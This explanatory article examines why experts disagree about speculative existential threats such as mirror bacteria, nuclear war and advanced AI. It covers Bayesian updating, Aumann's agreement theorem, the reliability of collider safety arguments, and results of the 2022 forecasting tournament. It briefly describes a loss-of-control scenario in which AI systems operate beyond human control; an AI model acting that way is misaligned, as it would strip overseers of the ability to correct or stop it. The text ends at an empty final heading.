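# Agreeing on what to do about speculative existential threats

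## Speculative threats, uncertain precautions and the kinds of agreement

An existential threat is a possible event that would cause human extinction or permanently destroy most of humanity's prospects. Proposed examples include asteroid impacts, nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Nobody has observed such an event from start to finish, so governments, funders and scientists must choose precautions based on incomplete evidence, and people with the same information often choose differently. Decision analysts, risk researchers and forecasters have studied why this happens and how people can agree on a response while still disagreeing about the danger.

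Mirror bacteria are a recent case. The main molecules of life can be left- or right-handed, like gloves, and all known organisms use the same forms for their DNA and proteins. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. At the end of 2024, an international group of scientists warned that such an organism would pose an existential risk to humanity, as Ireland (2026) recounts in *Danger in the mirror*. Its reversed molecules could evade many immune defences, which would put a large share of multicellular life at risk, according to slides hosted by the US National Academies. No mirror bacterium exists, but chemists have made mirror DNA and mirror proteins. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* cites an estimate that a complete mirror microbe would take 10 to 30 years and about half a billion dollars to make.

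A science funder has to decide now whether to keep paying for work that could lead to mirror bacteria. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American security non-profit, proposes that funders restrict money for high-risk mirror research and that suppliers screen customers who order critical materials. But mirror peptides and proteins seem to last longer in the body than ordinary ones, which makes them promising as drugs, according to BBC Science Focus, so a badly drawn restriction could deprive patients of treatments. Biologists also disagree about the danger. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, John Glass, one of the scientists behind the warning, says none of them had found a countermeasure strong enough to save the biosphere once mirror bacteria were loose. Andrew Ellington, who develops synthetic organisms at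 the University of Texas at Austin, expects mirror bacteria to compete badly and die out, and doubts the value of raising an alarm so far ahead of the technology.

### What makes a threat speculative

A speculative threat is one supported mainly by theory, analogy or partial evidence, with no past case of the full event. Calling a threat speculative describes the evidence for it, not whether it is real or how bad it would be. A precaution is any measure taken beforehand to prevent a threat, respond to it or survive it, such as a ban on certain experiments or a food stockpile. Usage of "existential risk" varies. The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, whose definitions AEI reprints, reserves the term for human extinction and has a separate term for events that would set civilisation back worldwide.

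That Act required a federal assessment of six hazards. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) carried it out in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, a report from the research organisation RAND. They judged how likely each hazard was and how good the evidence for it was. The table draws on their findings and lists the hazards roughly from strongest evidence to weakest.

| Hazard | Evidence | Likelihood |
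|---|---|---|
| Asteroid about 3 km across | Geological record of past impacts; telescope surveys | About once in 10 million years |
| Supervolcanic eruption | Geological record, with gaps | About once in 15,000 years |
| Warming above 4°C | Observations and climate models; weak on tipping points | Under 1% |
| Nuclear war | Direct effects well understood, indirect effects less so | From negligible to over 80% this century |
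| Engineered pandemic | Little | No figure |
| AI catastrophe | Little observation and little rigorous modelling | "Deeply uncertain"; no figure |

Mirror bacteria, which the Act did not mention, belong near the bottom. So does loss of control over advanced AI, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people cannot regain it, or can do so only at extreme cost. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review, experts' views on that scenario range from implausible to likely enough to deserve attention. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), researchers scored the existing experiments for validity and concluded that together they give the scenario only weak plausibility. They attributed this to immature testing methods and warned against reading it as a finding of low risk. The warning is fair,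 but it doesn't support a finding of high risk either. If the tests are too crude to detect the danger, a poor score should do little to change the views of either sceptics or people who are worried.

### Known odds, unknown odds and deep uncertainty

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished ignorance that people can reliably quantify from ignorance that they cannot. *Agreeing on Robust Decisions*, a World Bank paper (Kalra, Hallegatte and colleagues, 2014), illustrates the distinction with car crashes, whose odds anyone can calculate from ample records, and long-term patterns of land use, for which any stated odds would be neither reliable nor checkable. The odds of a large asteroid strike are roughly known, at once in 10 million years, or about 1 in 100,000 per century. Everyone can describe a nuclear war, but its odds are unknown, and estimates span almost the whole range from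 0 to 1.

Deep uncertainty is the wider condition in which the parties do not know, or do not agree on, how actions lead to outcomes or how likely the outcomes are. A funder deciding what to do about mirror bacteria, for example, has neither a probability nor an accepted account of how such a cell would fare in soil or in a lung, or of how much screening customers would delay anyone trying to build one. Kalra and colleagues, following an earlier definition by Robert Lempert and others, also include disagreement about how much the outcomes matter.

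A number can hide this condition. Kalra and colleagues cite a US survey in which professional economists forecast the next year's growth, a familiar quantity, and give a range that should contain the true figure nine times in ten. Between 1993 and 2010, the true figure fell outside the range in six of the 18 years, about three times as often as it should have.

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined and those that nobody has yet imagined. No one can attach a probability to the last group, because no one can list its members. To address this, they propose that one team write detailed scenarios and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimate the likelihood and the losses. US insurers already do part of this for terrorism. The government has asked them to estimate their losses from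 a fictional car bomb that scatters radioactive caesium over Atlanta.

### How people put numbers on unprecedented events

The fullest survey of methods is *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* by Beard, Rowe and Fox, published in 2020 and again in 2024 as a chapter of *An Anthology of Global Risk*. They gathered 67 published estimates covering 13 kinds of hazard and used their own informal judgement to rate each method on four criteria, including rigour, meaning how well it uses the little evidence there is.

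| Method | How it yields a number | Main weakness | Rigour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doomsday argument | Treats the present as a random point in human history | Uses no evidence about actual hazards | Very low |
| Extrapolation and toy models | Projects from past or smaller events, or multiplies the chances of each step in a chain | The same data can support very different answers | Low |
| Fault trees | Works backwards from the disaster through "and" and "or" branches | Copes badly with causes that affect one another | Medium |
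| Bayesian networks | Adds conditional probabilities between linked causes | The modeller's starting assumptions dominate when evidence is sparse | High to medium |
| Adapted large models | Reuses climate, pandemic or asteroid models | Most were not built for extreme outcomes | High |
| One expert's judgement | States a personal belief | Overconfidence; reasoning often hidden | Low to medium |
| Expert surveys | Takes the middle answer of many | Experts share biases | Medium |
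| Weighted opinion | Counts people with better records more heavily | Skill on short-range questions may not carry over | Low to medium |
| Structured elicitation | Has experts estimate, compare reasons and estimate again | Slow and costly; groups can conform or polarise | High to medium |
| Prediction markets | Reads the probability from the price of a bet | Nobody can collect on human extinction | Medium |

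Toy models can be less reliable than they seem. Two groups of researchers estimated the chance that influenza research would start a pandemic by multiplying the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that containment then fails. Although they used the same model, their estimates differed by a factor of more than ten million. Versions of the doomsday argument also give very different results. One gives a less than 2.5% chance that humanity will die out within 5,100 years, and another gives a 20% chance that it will die out within the next century.

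Historical records mislead in a more systematic way. Suppose asteroids of a certain size strike with a probability of 0.004 a year. A century of records will then contain no strike about two times in three, and an analyst who relies on such a record will underestimate the risk. Counting near misses helps correct this. The record can never include human extinction, because nobody would be left to consult it if that had happened.

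Almost half the sources that Beard and colleagues reviewed relied at least partly on subjective opinion, including every source on AI. Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts on short-range questions, but their advantage over ordinary experts shrank markedly on questions more than a year ahead. They have since made forecasts about extinction. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), written by workshop participants, still treats it as an open question whether superforecasters can usefully estimate even how much a given AI capability would help with one step of a cyberattack.

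Beard and colleagues pressed for wider use of structured elicitation, and AI researchers have taken it up. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), experts use the IDEA procedure (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) to estimate how much language models would help an attacker. They discuss their reasons openly, then give separate final estimates without having to reach consensus. This curbs overconfidence, but it cannot supply evidence the experts don't have.

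Beard and colleagues think that setting priorities and making trade-offs between risks require probability estimates. Willis and colleagues mostly declined to produce them, arguing that they would have little confidence in a probability from any source for new or poorly understood hazards, and that ranking such different hazards by probability would hide more than it revealed. Both positions have some merit. A very rough probability is useless for ranking hazards finely, but it may still be enough to settle a particular decision if every value in the plausible range supports the same choice, which depends on the precaution as much as on the threat.

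### Four questions and an inequality

People who disagree about a precaution may be disagreeing about any of four things:

1. Is the threat possible?
2. How likely is it?
3. Would the precaution work?
4. Is the precaution worth its cost?

A simple inequality connects them. Let *p* be the probability of the threat over some period, *L* the loss if it happens, *r* the share of the probability that the precaution removes, and *C* the cost of the precaution, including its side effects. Without the precaution the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With it, the probability falls to *p* × (1 − *r*), and people also pay *C*, so the total is *p* × (1 − *r*) × *L* + *C*. The second total is smaller than the first exactly when

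*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

and in that case the precaution is worth taking. The first question asks whether *p* is above zero, the second how large it is, and the third how large *r* is. The fourth compares the whole left-hand side with *C*. Dividing through by *r* × *L* gives the break-even probability, the value of *p* above which the precaution pays for itself.

The formula also covers measures for surviving a disaster, provided *p* is the probability of the permanent loss rather than of the event that triggers it. A food stockpile does not prevent a nuclear war, but it may lower the chance that one ends in extinction. The formula assumes that people can express *L* and *C* in the same unit and that they care only about the expected total. Someone who counts unborn generations will use a far larger *L* than someone who counts only the living. Many sceptics object that a large enough *L* can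 justify almost any expense at almost any *p*.

In practice, these questions have separate answers. For supervolcanoes, the evidence on *p* is fairly good, but Willis and colleagues found no credible way to prevent an eruption, so *r* is close to zero for prevention and only measures such as warning and evacuation remain. For AI, *p* is very uncertain, but there are many proposed precautions, from human oversight of high-stakes decisions to a pause in development. *C* also differs between threats. Limiting AI or mirror chemistry gives up some of the benefits of those technologies, while deflecting an asteroid gives up none. And *r* can be negative. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that acting on thin evidence may produce harmful policies, while waiting may leave society exposed.

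Studies often address one question and leave the others unanswered. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated how severe various AI risks are and said who should take responsibility for them. The organisers did not ask which measures would work, and acknowledged that their ranking therefore reflects perceived danger and not the value of acting. A budget based only on such a ranking would leave out *r* and *C*.

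Experts can also answer a different question from the one they were asked. Beard and colleagues describe how the researcher David Manheim asked infectious-disease specialists about a natural disease that kills a billion people. At first they disputed that it could happen. Manheim then pressed them for a fundamental reason why not, and asked what properties such a disease would need. Most then gave usable and fairly similar answers. The one who still called it impossible explained that public health measures would always stop the outbreak in time. This is a belief about *r* presented as a belief about *p*, and it strengthens the case for funding public health.

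### Agreement on facts, on probabilities and on a measure

Agreement also comes in several kinds. People can agree on a fact, such as that chemists have made mirror enzymes, on a probability, or on a measure, such as screening the customers who order mirror DNA. Kalra and colleagues call reaching these agreements in that order "agree-on-assumptions". They think it works badly under deep uncertainty, because the parties either get stuck on the forecast or settle on one and adopt a plan that fails if the forecast is wrong. The World Bank (2022) likewise notes in its guidance that disagreement about the future can lead to gridlock.

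The order is unnecessary because the inequality contains only the product of *p* and *r*. A person who puts the threat at 1% and thinks a measure would remove a twentieth of it has the same reason to act as a person who puts the threat at 0.1% and thinks the measure would remove half. If the measure is cheap, their products can differ, as long as both exceed *C* divided by *L*. A biologist who shares Ellington's view might support a record of who buys mirror DNA simply because it costs little and would catch other kinds of misuse. The World Bank's *Embracing Uncertainty for Better Decision-Making* (2016) makes the general point that people can back the same plan for very different reasons.

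Conversely, two people can agree on all the facts and probabilities but disagree about a ban, because one of them values the lost medicines more or trusts the enforcement less. More research on the threat will not resolve this disagreement.

Kalra and colleagues therefore recommend that the parties first test each option against many possible futures, then seek agreement on the option itself. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes the aim as better decisions rather than better predictions. Their worked examples come from fields such as water supply and flood management, where planners can calculate how a reservoir or a dike would perform under hundreds of different climates. Parties considering mirror bacteria or loss of control over AI have far less to calculate from, and may have to argue about *r* almost as much as they would have argued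 about *p*.

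## Why the same evidence can leave people far apart

Two people can study the same evidence, reason about it correctly and end up further apart than they began. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false. A probability of 25% is odds of 1 to 3, and a probability of 0.1% is odds of 1 to 999. In this form the rule is one multiplication:

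posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior is the probability a person gives a claim before seeing a piece of evidence, and the posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the probability unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers it.

### A sceptic and a worried person

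Suppose a sceptic gives a 0.1% chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and a worried person gives 25%. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports these as the median starting estimates of two groups that debated the question for eight weeks and barely converged. Now an experiment produces a result that both people consider ten times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it is not. The sceptic's odds rise from 1:999 to 10:999, or about 1%. The worried person's odds rise from 1:3 to 10:3, or about 77%. The table continues the example with further results of the same strength.

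| Results seen | Sceptic | Worried person | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 25% | 24.9 |
| 1 | 1.0% | 76.9% | 75.9 |
| 2 | 9.1% | 97.1% | 88.0 |
| 3 | 50.0% | 99.7% | 49.7 |
| 4 | 90.9% | 99.97% | 9.1 |

The sceptic needs three such results to reach even odds, and by then the worried person is almost certain. Neither is being stubborn, since both multiply their odds by the same number after each result. The worried person's odds therefore stay 333 times the sceptic's in every row, although the gap in percentage points grows and then shrinks.

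The results must also be independent. If the claim is true, seeing one result should not make the next any more likely, and the same must hold if it is false. Three experiments that share a faulty test provide little more evidence than one, and a sceptic who suspects a shared fault is right to keep their probability for the claim well below 50%.

Some people start from very different estimates. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. A prior of exactly zero would stay at zero whatever the evidence, since zero times any likelihood ratio is zero. Familiarity with the arguments may also matter. In the survey the paper reports, the AI experts least familiar with AI safety ideas were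 also the least concerned about catastrophe. Some of them may not have encountered the arguments that worry their colleagues, although people who are already worried may also read more about safety.

### When one result pushes people in opposite directions

The sceptic and the worried person agreed on what the experiment meant. When people disagree about what evidence means, the same evidence can push them further apart, as Nielsen and Stewart show in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*. In their example, two polling experts are forecasting an election between two parties, each with two possible candidates. One expert gives the first party a 42% chance of winning, and the other gives it 58%. They then learn who won the primaries. The first expert thinks the first party has picked its weaker candidate and the other party its stronger one, and lowers the estimate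 to 33%. The second expert thinks the first party has picked the strongest of all four candidates, and raises it to 67%. Both followed Bayes' rule, and neither held an extreme view beforehand.

The same evidence lowers the lower of two people's estimates and raises the higher one exactly when the likelihood ratio is below 1 for the person with the lower estimate and above 1 for the person with the higher one. A nuclear crisis that ends peacefully could have this effect if the analyst with the higher estimate sees evidence of how close leaders come to war, while the analyst with the lower estimate sees evidence that they step back in time.

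Even people who agree on a probability can end up far apart after seeing the same evidence. In another of Nielsen and Stewart's examples, one person thinks a claim is 10% likely to be true and another thinks it is 90% likely. Someone tosses a fair coin, and they consider the chance that the coin "matches" the claim, meaning heads if the claim is true and tails if it is false. Before seeing the result, both say 50%. When they see that the coin landed heads, their estimates change to 10% and 90%.

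In a 1979 experiment by Lord and colleagues, which Nielsen and Stewart describe, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same conflicting studies on whether it deters crime, and each side became more convinced of its own view. Later commentators said this violated any sensible rule for handling evidence. Nielsen and Stewart's examples refute that general claim, but they don't show that the people in the experiment were reasoning well, since bias could produce the same pattern.

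### Where the starting numbers come from

People often set a prior by choosing a comparison class, a group of past cases they consider similar, and looking at how often the event happened in it. But every case belongs to many classes. An analyst estimating the chance that a particular aircraft will crash could use the record of all aircraft, of that model or of that airline, and would get a different answer from each.

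For aircraft, the reference classes are large and all give low probabilities, but for advanced AI, different classes give very different probabilities. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the sceptics in their study relied on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, which makes a rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned group reasoned from what happens when a more intelligent species arrives. Humans, for example, drove many large mammals to extinction on most continents.

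Two people can agree on every fact about past inventions and still estimate the risk from advanced AI very differently, only because they disagree about which inventions are relevant. Suppose each person begins by treating every possible rate of catastrophe as equally likely and then observes *n* similar cases without one. The chance of catastrophe in the next case is then 1 ÷ (*n* + 2). Someone who counts 998 earlier inventions as similar to advanced AI, none of which ended humanity, gets 1 in 1,000, the sceptic's figure. Someone who counts only two of them gets 1 in 4, the worried person's figure.

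AI fits neither class well, because earlier inventions did not pursue goals of their own and mammoths did not design the humans who hunted them. Mirror bacteria pose the same problem. A biologist might compare them with laboratory organisms that fare badly in the wild, or with the dozen or two rabbits that Thomas Austin released in Australia in 1859, expecting little harm. The rabbits overran large parts of the country, as *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) recounts. Learning more about rabbits will not settle whether mirror bacteria resemble them.

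A person can also decline to give a single number. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a six-sided die. One side certainly has a star on it and three others might, so the probability of rolling a star is at least 1/6 and could be as high as 4/6. CSET proposes reporting both figures, called Belief and Plausibility, because ignorance matters more than randomness in AI risk. Some apparent disagreements may arise because a sceptic reports the lower figure, which the evidence supports, while a worried person reports the higher one, which the evidence doesn't rule out.

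### Why talking may not be enough

If two people start with the same prior and differ only because they have seen different evidence, they should come to agree after exchanging views. Aumann (1976) proved a precise version of this in *Agreeing to Disagree*. If two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. Common knowledge means that both people know something, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. People achieve it when they tell each other their estimates and trust each other.

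The proof starts with all the situations that their common knowledge leaves open. The first person's private information divides these into groups, and her estimate is the same in every group, so it must equal the average over all the situations. The same is true of the second person. Since they share a prior, the two averages are equal, and so are their estimates.

Aumann illustrates the theorem with a coin of unknown bias. Two people start out treating every bias as equally likely, and each tosses the coin once in private. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other sees tails and puts it at 1/3. When they exchange these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If they don't know how many tosses the other made, one exchange may not be enough, but they will reach the same number if they keep exchanging revised estimates.

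The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, quoted in Econlib (2015), argue that honest people who meet Aumann's conditions cannot knowingly disagree, because another person's opinion is a powerful summary of what that person knows.

The conditions are demanding, though, and two people can know each other's estimates and still disagree. In Aumann's example, one person's estimate is 1/2, the other's is 1/3 and each knows both figures, but they continue to disagree because the second person is unsure whether the first knows about the 1/3. For real threats, Bostrom and colleagues point out that common knowledge of honest estimates is hard to achieve among many parties, who may not even be able to identify one another. Sharing the underlying data can also be dangerous. A biologist who has found a way to make a pathogen deadlier may have good reason not to tell a sceptic exactly why she is alarmed.

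The assumption of a common prior is a bigger obstacle. The economist John Harsanyi argued that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann noted that his own theorem might count against this view, since people who respect each other's opinions do disagree heartily, but he thought another explanation might be that they suspect each other of systematic errors. He also said that reconciling estimates makes sense as an indirect way of exchanging information, but not if the estimates differ because of innate differences in priors. If the sceptic and the worried person differ because they chose different comparison classes, neither learns any new fact about AI from hearing the other's number.

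### Why more data may not arrive in time

In 1962 the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that, under certain conditions, enough shared observations will bring together the forecasts of two people with different priors. *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory* (Parmigiani, 2012) reproduces their interpretation. If the two people agree on which events have zero probability, each is certain that after some finite number of observations their opinions will become and remain close. "Close" means that their probabilities for every future event differ by no more than a chosen small amount.

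The requirement about zero probabilities is called absolute continuity. Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, describe it as agreement on what events are possible. Nielsen and Stewart argue that it assumes a great deal of agreement at the outset. When there are enough possible histories of the world, everyone must give zero probability to some events, and Bayes' rule doesn't require two people to choose the same ones. *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time* (1997) proves that two priors drawn at random, in a broad sense of "random", have no chance of merging. Scientists trained in the same field don't draw their priors at random, however, so this result is more a warning about how generally the merging theorem applies than a prediction about any particular dispute.

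The sceptic and the worried person in the table agree on what is possible, and they come within ten percentage points of each other after four results. Their problem is getting enough results. The theorem assumes an endless stream of shared observations and puts no limit on how many the two people will need. Craters and telescope surveys provide something like such a stream for asteroids, and estimates of the impact rate are based on it. Nobody can observe a series of human extinctions, so people can only collect indirect evidence, such as laboratory results and near misses, and they may also disagree about its likelihood ratio.

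Beard and colleagues conclude that priors matter disproportionately for existential threats, whereas in most sciences evidence eventually outweighs them. They therefore think even the doomsday argument, which scores very low for rigour, has some use as one way of choosing a prior.

### When the calculation may be wrong

Some sceptics rely on a detailed calculation instead of a comparison class, and the result can be extraordinarily small. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that nobody should take such a result at face value. A calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the soundness of the argument. Then

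P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

where P(*X* | *A*) is the probability of *X* if *A* is true. Suppose a report finds a risk of one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. The second half of the formula comes to one in a million, so the reader's estimate should be about a thousand times the report's. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

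A one in a thousand chance that the report is flawed is probably too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also distinguish between flaws in an argument's theory, its model and its calculations. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was wrong because the physics of his day did not include radioactive heating. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they had predicted. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software gave results in imperial units and another read them as metric.

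The main example is particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven in the United States, some people feared that it might create strange matter, a hypothetical substance that could convert the Earth into more of itself. Physicists responded with evidence from cosmic rays, which cause similar collisions throughout space. They estimated how much strange matter those collisions could produce, how magnetic fields would slow it, how often forming stars would absorb it and how many stars would explode as a result. They compared this with the number of exploding stars observed and calculated a risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation. But the argument had about 30 steps. If each had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere was about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk.

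In 2005, five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the argument for its safety. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because observers can exist only on planets that have survived. After correcting for this, they put the risk below one in a trillion per year. The flaw turned out to be harmless, but the people who approved the collider had not known about it.

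Ord and colleagues started from an acceptable death toll and worked out how safe the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, near Geneva, would have to be. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths among 6.5 billion people, the risk of disaster must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if only one safety argument in 10,000 were seriously flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and they saw no good basis for such a low figure. By contrast, *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a CERN physicist once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the collider would create a dangerous black hole, but no human argument is reliable enough to support that number.

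One objection is that doubt about a calculation could just as well lower the estimate. Ord and colleagues reply that when an estimate is already close to zero, almost any alternative is higher. The same reasoning pulls down estimates close to 100%, including Yampolskiy's 99%. Another objection is that taking such doubt seriously would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is safe. Ord and colleagues answer that without a plausible mechanism for disaster, dropping the pencil is no more likely to end the world than not dropping it. *Fundamental physics, existential risks and human futures* also criticises CERN's early arguments, but it warns of "Pascal's mugging", in which many tiny probabilities attached to enormous stakes overwhelm sensible decision-making.

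The weak point in the formula is P(*X* | not *A*), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. To estimate it, people have to fall back on their prior, which is what they would have believed had nobody made the argument. Someone who thinks physics experiments have always been harmless will choose a tiny number, and someone who thinks this one is unlike all the others will choose a larger one. The formula shows that a figure like 10⁻⁴⁰ is untenable, but these two people can't use it to work out a replacement.

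Several independent arguments help more than one very precise argument. A later study of possible black holes at CERN offered three, all of which would have to fail for a disaster to happen. It argued that the black holes would quickly evaporate, that stable ones would probably keep an electric charge and so have detectable effects when cosmic rays produced them, and that any able to consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

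### Whether to move towards someone who disagrees

Suppose the sceptic and the worried person have shared everything they know, and each considers the other equally informed and careful. Philosophers call such people epistemic peers and disagree about how they should respond to each other's conclusions. On the conciliatory view, a peer's disagreement is evidence that one has misread the original evidence, so one should become less confident. On the steadfast view, a person who has reasoned well may keep her conclusion even though a peer rejects it.

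The conciliatory view is most convincing when there is one right answer and both people usually find it. If two friends split a restaurant bill and get different totals, each should suspect a slip. Nielsen and Stewart question whether this carries over to disputes like the one about AI. If two people can share all their evidence and still differ without either having made a mistake, it is unclear why disagreement alone should lower anyone's confidence. Bostrom and colleagues, by contrast, think people in a dispute should ideally allow for their own fallibility and adjust their estimates when others disagree. Both points have force, because people who choose different comparison classes haven't made an arithmetical slip, but they may still have judged badly.

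People who do conciliate need a way to average their estimates. The simple average of 0.1% and 25% is about 12.6%, while the geometric mean of the odds (the square root of their product) gives about 1.8%. With the simple average, the answer also depends on when the pair see new evidence. If they average first and then see a result with a likelihood ratio of 10, they reach 59%, but if they see the result first, they reach 39%. The geometric mean of the odds gives 15% in either order, which is a reason to prefer it, though it doesn't prove that 1.8% is the right place to start.

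If a precaution has a break-even probability of 1%, both averages are above it, so a conciliatory sceptic would support the precaution with either method. At a break-even probability of 5%, only the simple average is high enough to justify the precaution. If both people are steadfast, the worried person supports the precaution at either threshold and the sceptic opposes it.

People may also refuse to accept each other as peers. A superforecaster can point to years of accurate predictions, and an AI researcher can reply that those predictions were about elections and wars over the next few months. Each then has a reason to discount the other's opinion, and because humanity has never gone extinct, no track record can show which of them judges such risks better.

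## What happened when experts tried to agree on the odds

Since 2022, several research teams have brought together people who disagree about existential threats, or polled them repeatedly, to see whether their estimates would converge. The largest forecasting tournament on these threats was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran from June to October 2022. Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, points out in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that people debating policy on such risks rely on forecasts but rarely say what probability they start from. The organisers asked 169 people to write down their probabilities and defend them.

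### The 2022 tournament

About half the participants were superforecasters. The rest were experts, including AI researchers, synthetic biologists and people who study existential risk in general. Participants forecast alone, then in teams drawn from their own group, then in mixed teams. In the fourth stage, they read another team's reasoning before giving final answers. FRI offered bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted the others' forecasts. It could not pay anyone for being right about 2100, so it is testing whether skill at predicting other people's forecasts is an early sign of reliability.

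The table gives median probabilities for the period up to 2100. A catastrophe here means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The overall figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, and the nuclear figures come from readers' discussion beneath it. The AI figures come from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues.

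| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Experts' figure ÷ superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, any cause | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |
| Extinction, any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.4 |

FRI reported that the groups were furthest apart, in percentage points, on AI and closest on nuclear war. For extinction, the experts' median was between seven and eight times the superforecasters' in both cases. The gap in percentage points is wider for AI because both groups thought AI was more likely to cause extinction. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for biological and nuclear risks, so part of the disagreement is probably about how fragile the world is and has little to do with any particular argument about AI.

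Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, neither side had materially moved the other. They suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, especially on long-range questions, where nobody would soon prove them wrong. As support, they note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long range but not the short range, and overestimated how worried the others were. This is some evidence of bias, but only among the most worried. Someone who expects the danger to begin with systems that don't exist yet would also make ordinary short-range forecasts and extreme long-range ones. People with different priors can also fail to converge without being biased.

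The sample and the format both limit what the tournament can show. According to the readers' discussion, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which many people prioritize existential threats. One participant recalled waiting more than a week for replies in the discussions and forgetting the subject by the time they came. Another doubted that written comment threads could ever change minds on questions this complicated.

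The smallest estimates may also partly reflect how the question was asked. In a separate survey of the public, FRI found that people gave estimates of extinction about a million times lower when it asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than when it asked for percentages. An FRI employee replied in the discussion that experts and superforecasters were probably less affected, because they had thought about the subject before or were more used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much weaker effect could account for the whole gap between the two groups.

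### How the early forecasts turned out

By 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate.

Both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results that occurred on three tests of language models and the International Mathematical Olympiad, and experts had given 24.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025. In 2022, the median expert had expected this in 2030 and the median superforecaster in 2035.

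On climate technology, both groups made the opposite mistake and expected faster progress than occurred. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, when superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts had expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, so they were more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology.

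The typical participant did no better than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. Many of the questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and such questions favour simple rules. They are also a poor test of whether someone can foresee an abrupt change, which most existential threats would involve.

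FRI found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-run risk, so neither sceptics nor worried people can claim the better record. The wrong forecasts about AI count against low risk estimates that relied on slow progress. They should matter much less to someone who expected rapid progress but thought people would keep control of the results. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

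### Eight weeks of organised argument

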